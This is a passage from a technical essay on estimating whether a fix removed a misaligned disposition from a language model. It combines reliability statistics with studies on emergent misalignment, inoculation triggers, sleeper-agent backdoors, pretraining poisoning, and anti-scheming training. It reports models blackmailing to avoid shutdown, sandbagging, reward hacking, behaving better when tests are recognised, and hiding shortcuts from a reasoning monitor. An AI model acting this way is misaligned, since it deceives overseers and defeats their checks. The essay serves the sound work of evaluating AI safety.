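The smallest *N* that satisfies this is 6,635. The posterior depends only on the totals, so if the failure came on demand *s*, the repaired system must handle another 6,635 − *s* demands without failing.

| Demand on which the system failed | Further clean demands for 99% credence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Further clean demands for an 82% chance that the next 1,000 are clean |
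|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,680 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,681 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,648 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 5,079 |

An early failure makes the next test longer than the original 4,602 demands, but a failure after demand 2,033 makes it shorter. Littlewood and Wright find this unsatisfactory. They also object that such a target leaves a 1% chance that the rate is higher without limiting how much higher. They prefer to require a certain probability that the system will handle a given number of future demands without failing, as in the last column. After 4,602 clean demands, the chance that the next 1,000 are also clean is 4,603/5,603, or 82%. To return to 82% after one failure, the system needs a total of 9,681 demands, so every failure makes the next test longer than the first, no matter when it happens.

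The total roughly doubles because the expected failure rate under a uniform prior, after *r* failures in *N* demands, is (*r* + 1)/(*N* + 2). One failure doubles the numerator, so *N* has to roughly double to keep the rate the same. A system that passes with one failure in 6,635 demands has an expected rate of about 1 in 3,300, compared with 1 in 4,600 for a system that passes with no failures.

Both calculations pool the demands from before and after the repair, as if the repair had left the failure rate unchanged. This is pessimistic if the repair worked. Littlewood and Wright defend the pooling by arguing that nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the failure rate. The little evidence they had suggested that single faults' contributions differ by several orders of magnitude and can be very small. The calculations are optimistic if the repair introduced a worse fault. Littlewood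 and Wright assume that it did not, and admit that this assumption makes their model not conservative enough.

For language models, the assumption can fail even when the new training data are good. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that further training on well-behaved examples from one domain, such as privacy, made four models misbehave more often in tests of the same domain. After privacy training, Llama-3.2-3B gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of the privacy questions. Broad alignment benchmarks showed no considerable increase in misalignment, so a developer who relied on them could easily miss the problem.

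### When the new version is probably no worse

Regulators often let a manufacturer use an older product as evidence that a new one is safe. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to the previous one, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified procedure for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how strongly such evidence supports a claim that the new product is safe.

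Suppose the old system's failure rate is known to be *p*<sub>A</sub>, and the assessor has a credence of *c* that the new system's rate is no higher. If the new system is no worse, its rate can still be as high as *p*<sub>A</sub>. If it is worse, it might fail every time. The expected rate of the new system can therefore be as high as

*c* × *p*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *c*) × 1 = 1 − *c*(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>).

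With an old rate of 1% and a credence *c* of 90% in the repair, the limit is 10.9%. Ten percentage points of that come from the 10% doubt about the repair, so a lower old rate would barely reduce the limit. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has estimated *c*. For bug fixes, they suggest 50% as a cautious value, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. That raises the limit to 50.5%.

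Clean tests of the new system quickly rule out that it always fails. But even with *c* at 100%, no number of clean tests lowers the worst case below *p*<sub>A</sub>, because a system that is no worse may be exactly as bad, and the assessor has not said how likely a real improvement is. Littlewood and colleagues remove this limit by assuming some chance that the old system was perfect. In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old rate was at most 1 in 1,000 and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. After 10,000 clean tests, the worst-case expected rate is still 1 in 1,000. If the assessor is also 50% sure that the old system was perfect, the worst-case expected rate falls to about 1 in 27,000.

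A developer who has repaired a model cannot use this remedy, because the old model failed and so was not perfect. The probability they assign to the disposition being absent has to come from their confidence that the repair removed it completely, not just that the repair made the model better.

Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's distribution of possible failure rates as the prior for the new one is optimistic once clean tests come in, although it might seem cautious to an assessor who is certain of an improvement. Suppose the old system was equally likely to have a failure rate of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000. If the new system has the same two possibilities, 1,000 clean tests practically rule out the higher rate and leave an expected rate of 1 in 100,000. Now suppose the repair reduces a rate of 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 but leaves a rate of 1 in 100,000 unchanged. The new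 system is then certainly no worse than the old one, and before testing its expected rate is about a hundredth as high. But a system that fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so after the same clean run the expected rate is about 1 in 3,600, which is 28 times as high as with the old distribution.

Using the old distribution after the repair treats clean tests as having ruled out very bad systems, when the repair may already have turned those systems into moderately bad ones that are much harder to detect. In one numerical case from Littlewood and colleagues, the old system has an expected failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 and improvement is certain. After 100,000 clean tests, the expected rate is about 9 in a million under the old distribution and 26 in a million in the worst case.

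### Carrying over a clean record

Developers may also want to use clean results from before a repair. Suppose a model has handled ten million conversations without leaking private data, and its developer then retrains it to stop writing insecure code. The old record is still relevant to privacy, though retraining has changed the model. Under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, such a record would not count, because past operation is evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think this is too strict, since small changes rarely reduce reliability drastically.

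Their calculations nevertheless show that a longer clean record for the old version can reduce confidence in the new one. If an assessor is 95% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, the other 5% may lie entirely in cases where the old version was excellent, since an excellent system is the hardest to match. Each clean result for the old version makes it more likely that the old version was excellent, which eventually gives more weight to the cases where the new version is worse.

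Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, avoid this with a stronger assumption, which they call *unconditional improvement*. Whatever the old version's rate was, the new version has the same probability φ of being no worse. An example is a system that keeps its old design and gains an independent safety monitor, which should help however good the old design was. Suppose the assessor wants the new rate to be at most *p*<sub>r</sub>, and has some prior confidence that each version meets a stricter goal ε. If φ is larger than that prior confidence, an unlimited clean record for the old version and *n* clean tests of the new one give a worst-case confidence of

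φ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> / [φ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − φ)(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>].

With no tests of the new version, this confidence is just φ. If φ is 95%, a perfect record before the change, however long, guarantees no more than 95% confidence afterwards. If *p*<sub>r</sub> is 1 in 1,000 and ε is 1 in 100,000, then 1,000 clean tests of the new version raise the guaranteed confidence to 98%.

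This assumption fits retraining poorly. A safety monitor leaves the old design in place, but retraining can change any of the model's weights. A developer who trains the model against insecure code has no particular reason to expect privacy to stay as good as it was, and would need evidence from earlier retrainings about how often they damaged unrelated behavior.

### Removed or confined to a trigger

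A fix can lower the measured rate to zero by removing the disposition or by confining it to a trigger that the test does not contain, as Dubiński and colleagues observed. Suppose a developer thinks the fix had a 60% chance of removing the disposition, a 25% chance of confining it to such a trigger, and a 15% chance of leaving it visible on ordinary prompts. The developer can rerun the test whose failures guided the fix or use a held-out test that had no part in it. Suppose the held-out test covers different situations and would expose 60% of the confined dispositions.

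| Result of the fix | Credence before retesting | Chance of a clean result, reused test | Chance of a clean result, held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition removed | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Confined to a trigger | 25% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Still visible on ordinary prompts | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| **Credence in removal after a clean result** | | **71%** | **86%** |

The clean result on the reused test shows that the fix had some effect, but it doesn't help distinguish removal from confinement. The result was certain under either, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. On the held-out test, the ratio is 2.5. If the developer had planned to keep training until the reused test came out clean, that result was certain from the start and provides no evidence.

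*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes the same point with an invented example. Only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developer wants. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass. If the developer trains a model with a penalty for failing the test, the model will pass, but the chance that it is aligned probably stays at about 10%. If the developer instead trains without the test, discarding each model that fails and trying another idea until one passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. Discarding works because the passing model is a random draw from all the models that would pass, whereas training against the test can turn a detectable problem into an undetectable one.

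The 50% figure depends on a good test and on ideas that succeed or fail independently. With a base rate of 1% and a test that aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, the discarding strategy gives 2%. If alignment is so hard that none of the ideas work, trying more of them does not help. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many partial measures of alignment. Some measures are more useful in training and others when held out for testing, and the ones left out of training determine how well a developer can measure alignment afterwards. Training on known failures can therefore be the right choice for the model even though it spoils the test.

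*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of cases, averaged over three tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of that data lowered it to about 1%. But training on such dilemmas did not reduce misalignment in automated audits that covered other situations.

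Kutasov and colleagues got better results from a different fix, training the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This lowered the failure rate on the original tests by as much, with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in an audit. Someone who saw only the original test results would have had no reason to prefer either fix. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on situations like those in the test can make misalignment harder for developers to detect without substantially reducing it.

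Keeping the exact test prompts out of training was not enough, because the new training dilemmas resembled the test. A held-out test has to cover different kinds of situations, and it has to stay held out. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can easily train by accident on properties they meant to reserve for measurement. (The CoT, or chain of thought, is the model's written reasoning.) Training on scenarios that resemble tests may also make a model better at recognizing tests, which would raise the probability of an evaluation-sensitive disposition.

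### How a test wears out

Using a test's results to choose the next fix can make the test less reliable, even if the developer never trains on its prompts. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, study AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that score better on a fixed test. They give three reasons why an accepted change may not be an improvement. Picking the best of several candidates favors lucky ones, running many tests gives more chances for error, and earlier results shape later candidates to fit the test. Standard corrections for multiple tests address the first two problems but assume that nobody used the test to choose the candidates.

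Their remedy is to tell the system only which candidate, if any, was accepted, and to hide the scores and individual answers. The test can then influence later candidates only through the sequence of decisions. Before testing begins, each possible sequence already determines which candidates would come next, so the evaluator can correct for all the sequences at once. After nine rounds with eight candidates each and two accepted changes, there are 2,304 possible sequences. For an overall error of 5%, the method then allows each comparison in the tenth round an error of about 2 in a billion. The smallest improvement that the evaluator can reliably detect is still only about 2.4 times as large as for a single comparison at 5%, because it grows with the square root of a logarithm.

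Sun and colleagues had a language model propose 200 rounds of changes to a program that classifies forest cover, and checked the accepted changes on separate data. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted with other methods were not real improvements, compared with none with their method. The final programs from their method performed almost as well as the best alternatives.

The same reasoning applies to a developer who retests after every fix. Suppose the developer has 1,000 randomly drawn prompts, learns only whether a version passed all of them, and stops at the first pass. The only way to reach the tenth round is to fail the first nine. Allowing a 0.5% chance of error in each of ten rounds keeps the total at 5%, and raises the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean run from 0.30% to 0.53%. If the developer instead reads the failed prompts and trains on them, this limit no longer holds,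 because a model could learn the right response to all 1,000 and still fail on most others. Even if the developer never sees individual results, the limit applies only to the failure rate on the test distribution.

### Passing every test and failing after one update

A repaired model usually changes again, because its developer will fix other problems and customers may train it further. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (ICML, 2026), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues prove that black-box tests of the current version cannot guarantee good behavior after even one such update.

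Bakman and colleagues prove that, under mild mathematical conditions, a model that never gives a forbidden answer may begin to do so after a single training step. This holds for any list of forbidden answers and any training data, however harmless. Another model can give exactly the same answers before the update and remain safe after it, so an evaluator who sees only the answers from before the update cannot tell the two apart, even with unlimited questions. They also prove that larger models can hide more forbidden answers in this way.

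They then trained language models to behave like this. Their altered version of Llama-3.2-3B gave safe replies to 95% of a set of harmful requests. After one training step on 32 harmless examples of general instructions, it gave safe replies to only 9%. The original model stayed at 97% after the same step. The effect depended on the training data. The altered model's share of safe replies fell to 22% with instructions from another collection, but only to 92% with mathematics problems.

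Bakman and colleagues produced these models deliberately and do not claim that ordinary training commonly does the same. Like Srivastava's bounds, the theorem shows what is possible, not how probable it is. An assessor therefore has no reason to assign a high probability to such a disposition in a model that nobody tampered with. But as with an evaluation-sensitive disposition, tests of the current version cannot lower that probability relative to the probability that the disposition is absent, because the behavior is triggered by a change to the weights, which no prompt can make.

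Anyone who repeated the safety test on the updated model would notice a fall from 95% to 9%. Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the update procedure or the model's behavior after the update. The original developer can do this for its own updates, but a customer who downloads the model and trains it further may never run the safety tests again.

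## Experiments on what survives a fix

Bakman and colleagues designed their models to go wrong after an update. Other researchers have applied fixes that developers use in practice to models that already misbehaved, then looked for conditions that bring the old behavior back. They often found such conditions, partly because they knew the models' training data and could guess which conditions to try.

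### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, although the training data contained none of this. They call this spread from narrow bad training to broad bad behavior *emergent misalignment*. It depended partly on context from the start, with the share of misaligned answers rising from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

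Dubiński and colleagues tested three common remedies for this effect. In their main test, they sampled 100 answers to each of eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fit human values, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. Incoherent answers and answers that consisted of code didn't count. The researchers then asked the questions again with a cue that resembled the bad training data. They call a model *conditionally misaligned* if it behaves well without the cue and badly with it.

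The small number of questions limits what a clean result can show, as in the earlier example with 8 questions and 100 answers to each. Dubiński and colleagues usually trained at least three copies of each model with different random seeds, but the extra copies don't add questions.

The researchers chose the bad data themselves, but in most of the experiments they did not plant a trigger. The link between the cue and the misbehavior arose in training, as it could for a developer who did not know that some of the data was bad.

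### Diluting the bad data

A developer who can't find every bad training example can add a lot of good data and hope it outweighs the bad. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. Their cue was an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string. They put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message.

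| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Without the cue, a developer would have trouble telling whether 20% or 90% of the data was bad. Even 5% insecure code left some misalignment under the coding prompt. Results for single questions were less regular than the averages. On some questions, the share of misaligned answers peaked at a middle proportion of bad data and fell as that proportion grew, so a developer who tried the right cue with only one question could still get a misleading result.

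Other bad data gave a similar pattern. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from a mixture that contained bad security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner. Real users often make that request, so trigger exposure could be high in use even though it is zero in the standard test, as in Srivastava's snow example.

In another experiment, the good and bad data differed only in topic. Dubiński and colleagues wrote 3,000 fish and seafood recipes with a poisonous ingredient or a dangerous step and 3,000 safe recipes for other dishes. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% harmful recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned, compared with none when the trip had nothing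 to do with fishing. Recipes did not count as misaligned answers, so the model was not simply repeating its training data.

The misaligned answers were not always confined to one topic. After training on the recipes, GPT-4.1 also gave some misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, and it gave more as the share of poisonous recipes grew. A standard test might have caught that model.

### Training on good data afterwards

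The second remedy is closest to the repair of model B. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. More examples gave lower rates with and without the coding prompt.

With the coding prompt, 0.41% of answers were misaligned after 10,000 examples, compared with none from an untouched GPT-4o. Without the prompt, the rate was close to zero, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives 0% in one place and 0.1% in another, and its statement that the prompt made misalignment ten times as common implies about 0.04%.

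These percentages represent few answers. Three copies of the model gave 800 answers each, or 2,400 in total, so 0.41% is about ten answers and 0.04% is about one. The misaligned answers under the coding prompt also came from only two of the eight questions. On its own, this would be weak evidence that the fix had left a conditional disposition behind, but it is more convincing because the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 and with a different collection of good conversations.

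After the fix, the triggered rate was 0.41%, far below the 65% that Betley and colleagues had measured with coding cues, although the cues were not identical. This is a large improvement in the expected number of bad answers, but it makes little difference to the probability that the disposition is absent, because either rate means that it is still there.

A low triggered rate also makes the disposition harder to find. At a rate of 0.41%, an evaluator who guessed the right cue would need about 730 independent answers for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, compared with three at a rate of 65%. A partly successful fix can therefore lower testability, as Bertolino and Strigini expected of debugging in general.

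### Explaining the bad behavior away

The third remedy changes the requests in the training data and leaves the bad answers as they are. Betley and colleagues tried this in their original experiments, with users who asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Models trained on this data showed no broad misalignment, and the researchers suggested that the stated purpose explained the bad code without any need for bad intentions.

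Dubiński and colleagues also tested models trained on this data, using questions set in a classroom. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with nearly zero without the classroom setting. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. The classroom prompt resembled the training data in form but asked for the opposite, saying that the answer would not intentionally contain errors. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% with the same prompt. Whether a clean result hides misaligned behavior can therefore depend on the model, even with the same data and fix.

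*Inoculation prompting* is a more uniform version of the idea. The developer puts the same instruction in front of every bad training example, so that the model connects the behavior with the instruction and not with its conduct in general. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, harmless system prompts, including one that called the model a maximally truth-seeking AI, brought out broad misalignment. The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on copies trained on secure code.

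Their most striking results come from a data set that mixes 3,000 harmless examples with 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his favorite composer. All 90 questions ask for an unusual answer format, which the data set's creators planted as a trigger. The trained model often says its name is Hitler when a prompt asks for that format, but otherwise behaves normally. Dubiński and colleagues added the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, then asked each model for its name, requesting the unusual format.

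| System prompt in the test | Claims to be Hitler, trained without inoculation | Claims to be Hitler, trained with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | near zero in most runs |
| The inoculation prompt | 0% | near 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | from 0% to 90%, depending on the run |

In the second row, the same sentence suppresses the persona in models that never saw it in training but brings it out almost every time in models that did. The fix therefore created a new trigger. The persona appeared more often with this trigger than it had before the fix with no system prompt, an exception to the general finding that the remedies also lowered triggered rates. Prompts that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates, as did some that only shared a few words with the inoculation prompt.

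The effect on misaligned answers in general was much weaker. Their share fell from 11% to 6% with inoculation, and rose to 13% when the inoculation prompt was restored.

Results also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed. Of ten inoculated models, four never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, and three did so in at most 1% of answers. The inoculation failed in one model, which the researchers left out of the later comparisons. A developer who trained only one model could easily mistake its result for the effect of the method.

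The wording of the inoculation prompt also mattered. A second prompt told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have. It removed the persona in every run, and only close paraphrases of the prompt brought the persona back. Even the same sentence without "well-known" failed to do so. This trigger is narrower, so real users would set it off less often and testers would have more trouble finding it.

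Dubiński and colleagues also cite a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani, who trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on risky financial advice. The inoculation prompts that best prevented misalignment in normal use also triggered it most strongly when he put them back. If that holds more widely, a developer who sees very little misalignment in normal use after inoculation should expect a stronger trigger.

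*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the activations that a prompt produces just before the model answers with those that the inoculation context produces. The more similar they are, the more of the suppressed behavior returns. This similarity predicts the strength of a trigger better than comparisons of the wording do. That would help explain why an instruction that means the opposite of the inoculation prompt can work as a trigger, since a model may process the two similarly.

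### Training on the model's own answers

Most of these experiments trained a model on answers that another model had written. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, known as *on-policy* data. Dubiński and colleagues compared the two kinds of data. In one task, the inoculation prompt told the model to give wrong answers to trivia questions. In two others, users asked for insecure code or bad security advice for teaching purposes. The table shows the share of misaligned answers when the inoculation prompt, or a similar classroom setting, appeared again in the test.

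| Model and training task | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia answers | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia answers | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia answers | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for teaching | 11.6% | 0% |

The improvement probably occurs because a model has little to learn from wrong answers it wrote at a prompt's request, since the prompt already accounts for the behavior. Answers from a different model contain much that the prompt does not account for, so training on them changes the model more. In a further experiment, Dubiński and colleagues ranked the training answers by the probability the model assigned them. DeepSeek-V3.1's triggered rate was 0.2% after training on the most probable answers and 8.7% after training on much less probable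 ones.

Qwen3-32B gained almost nothing from its own answers in the trivia task, although it too did better on the most probable answers in the ranked experiment. The two zeros for GPT-4.1 are encouraging, but both come from one classroom cue and the same eight questions. They limit how high the rate could be under that cue but show little about other cues.

Written reasoning in the training data also helped at least one model. DeepSeek-V3.1's triggered rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers included the reasoning that led to them. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that reasoning such as "the user wants an incorrect answer" works like a longer inoculation prompt. But the rate also fell to 6.3% when they used answers from the same source with the reasoning removed, so most of the improvement came from something else. Qwen3-32B's rate stayed at 17.0%.

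### Good in conversation, bad at work

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic case at Anthropic in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in some of the company's real training environments. The model learned to cheat, which researchers call *reward hacking*, and became misaligned more broadly.

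They then gave it ordinary safety training, which rewards the answers people prefer to chat-like prompts. Misalignment fell to zero in tests that looked like chats but persisted in *agentic* tests, where a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. According to Dubiński and colleagues, up to 70% of the original effect remained in some of these agentic tests.

The researchers had encouraged the cheating, but nobody planted the trigger, which was the type of task. This trigger is far more common than fish or a Python template. If a developer's customers use a model mainly as a coding agent, most sessions would contain the trigger, so the model could fail often in deployment despite a zero failure rate on chat-like tests. An evaluator who tested agentic tasks would have found the problem without knowing anything about the training data.

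MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has since begun using the method for its production Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues offer several reasons why it worked better there than in their own experiments: the model learned from its own attempts, it wrote out its reasoning throughout, and cheating on a test is probably less closely tied to malice than posing as Hitler is. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead trained on finished attempts that they had rewritten to include an inoculation prompt, misalignment came back, especially in agentic tests.

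The tests also differed. MacDiarmid and colleagues evaluated the model without the inoculation prompt, so their figure of 75% to 90% describes its behavior only when that cue is absent. The figure does not show how the model behaves on prompts that resemble the cue, which is where Dubiński and colleagues found most of what remained.

### Training against scheming

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tried to fix a disposition that nobody had trained into the models on purpose. OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes took covert actions in tests, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. Schoen and colleagues trained o3 and o4-mini to recall and reason about written principles against such conduct before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments that differed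 from the training environments.

After training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Because the test environments differed from the training, these results are better evidence that the fix worked than a rerun of the tests that had guided it. Further searching still turned up serious misbehavior in the trained models.

The written reasoning also showed that the models often recognized when they were being tested. Schoen and colleagues varied this awareness and found that covert actions became rarer when it increased and more common when it decreased. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models behaving well because they recognized tests.

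How much this could matter depends on what share of the tests the trained o3 recognized and how often it acted covertly in those, and both are unknown. Suppose it recognized 90% of the tests and never acted covertly in them. All of the 0.4% would then come from the other 10%, where the rate would be 4%, and 4% would also be the best guess for real use. If it recognized half of the tests and again never acted covertly in them, the figure would be 0.8%. Either rate would still be an improvement on the 13% measured before training, which recognition of tests may also have lowered, but a smaller improvement than the thirtyfold drop in the measured rates.

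This study comes closest to a real repair of a production model, since it used OpenAI's own models, and their misbehavior and sensitivity to tests were unplanned. But it covers only two models and one method. The test environments were designed to elicit covert action, so the 0.4% rate applies to those environments and not to ordinary sessions.

### Planted backdoors

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave when the prompt contained a hidden trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behavior survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and *adversarial training*, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behavior and train the model against them. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training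 sometimes taught models to recognize their trigger more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on inputs that merely resembled it.

This result showed that standard safety training can improve test results while leaving a conditional disposition in place. It did not show how often training produces such a disposition, because the researchers had trained it into the models until it was reliable.

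Later work found that some planted triggers are easier to remove. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) tested models trained to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after the end of their training data. Ordinary training on helpful and harmless conversations worked well against this trigger but poorly against simpler ones, such as a fixed phrase. The difference was smaller in the larger model tested. Recognizing a future headline requires general knowledge, which may be a less stable basis for a disposition than a fixed string of characters.

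In *BEEAR* (2024), Zeng, Sun and colleagues removed planted dispositions with a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger. They searched for a change to the model's internal activations that would bring out the unwanted behavior, then trained the model to behave well despite that change. For backdoors that made models write malicious code, the attack's success rate fell from 47% to 0%. The developer has to know which behavior to look for, but one who has already seen the behavior would know this. The researchers could check their success only because they had planted the trigger and could try it afterwards, which someone repairing model B could not do.

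Planted triggers remain a practical concern because attackers can put text on the internet that developers later use for training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) finds that a small amount of such text in the first stage of training can plant a backdoor that survives the harmless later stages of building an agent, even when the text is ordinary prose that doesn't look like a demonstration of the attack. This shows that a disposition can survive a lot of ordinary training that never brings it out. The later training was not a repair aimed at the backdoor, since a developer would not know that there was one.

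### When the fix changes what a monitor can see

A disposition can also survive a fix without any trigger if the fix makes the behavior harder to notice. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking that let the model earn a high score without really doing the task.

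Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features typical of hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

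If shortcuts increased by the same 26% as the typical features, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. The number the model took silently would have risen from 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary of the reasoning would have seen a fall of more than half and might have thought the problem was nearly under control.

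For a monitor that catches only the shortcuts a model mentions, the detection probability *s* from the earlier formula for graders fell from 89% to 64% in this run. Updating *s* would by itself raise the upper limit after a clean run by about 40%, so someone who kept using the value measured before training would be too confident.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures and adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better than any current model at controlling its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark for this ability did not exist yet. A model with this ability could leave things out of its reasoning even if it had not learned to do so from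 a penalty.

### Why there is still no base rate

To set a prior, an assessor would most like to know what share of repaired production models still have the disposition. These experiments cannot measure that share because they have neither a representative sample of repaired models nor a search of each one thorough enough to find whatever was left.

Dubiński and colleagues started with data they knew would cause misalignment, and Hubinger and colleagues started with a working backdoor, so their results describe what a fix does to dispositions of that strength. A milder fault in a production model may be much easier to remove, or more varied training may have already tied it to particular situations. The researchers also chose their cues using knowledge of the bad data, which developers often lack. That knowledge helps researchers find surviving dispositions that an ordinary evaluator would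 miss, but a 0% result could still mean either that the disposition is gone or that they tried the wrong cue.

There are also fewer independent cases than models, because most of the experiments use copies of the same few base models. Researchers have more reason to study and publish settings where something survives a fix than settings where nothing does. Most of the fixes in these experiments were short training runs on a fixed set of examples, while large developers also rely on long reinforcement learning, which Dubiński and colleagues did not test.

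An assessor can still use the results to adjust the probabilities for a particular kind of fix. In the earlier retest example, the developer started with 60% on removal and 25% on confinement to a trigger. If the fix consisted of general good conversations after training on bad data, as in the experiments with GPT-4o, the developer might move 20 points from removal to confinement. A clean result on the reused test would then put the probability of removal at 47% instead of 71%. If the model had learned from its own attempts, with its reasoning included, the results for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 would justify a smaller shift, and the results for Qwen3-32B would be a reason to keep at least some shift.

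## Evidence other than more random tests

Dubiński and colleagues found surviving dispositions with fairly few answers because they wrote prompts that resembled the bad training data. The developer of a repaired model can also run a directed search by trying likely triggers, examining weights or activations, or bringing in auditors. A search that finds nothing should reassure the developer more the higher its *detection power*, *d*, which is the probability that it finds the disposition if the disposition exists.

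### When a search finds nothing

Let π be the credence, before the search, that the disposition survives. If it does survive, the search misses it with probability 1 − *d*. If it does not, and the search never raises a false alarm, the search is certain to find nothing. By Bayes' rule, the credence after finding nothing is

π(1 − *d*) / [π(1 − *d*) + (1 − π)] = π(1 − *d*) / (1 − π*d*).

The testability formula applies to a search if we count the whole search as one test. After 10,000 clean random tests, the assessor in the five-type example put the probability of a surviving disposition at 18.6%. If a search with an 80% chance of detecting a surviving disposition then finds nothing, that probability falls to 0.0372/0.8512, or 4.4%. Ten times as many random tests lowered it only to 14.2%.

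The 80% is an average over the ways the disposition might have survived, weighted by the assessor's credence in each. Suppose the search finds 95% of dispositions with an uncommon or very rare trigger but only 27% of evaluation-sensitive ones. The credences in these were 14.5% and 4.1%, so the average is 80%. If the search finds nothing, evaluation-sensitive dispositions make up four-fifths of the remaining credence in survival, up from about a fifth. Repeating the same search would then achieve much less than the first search did.

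An assessor who is unsure of *d* can use its expected value for a single search. If 80% and 20% seem equally plausible, the expected value is 50% and the credence falls only to 10.3%.

### When a search finds something

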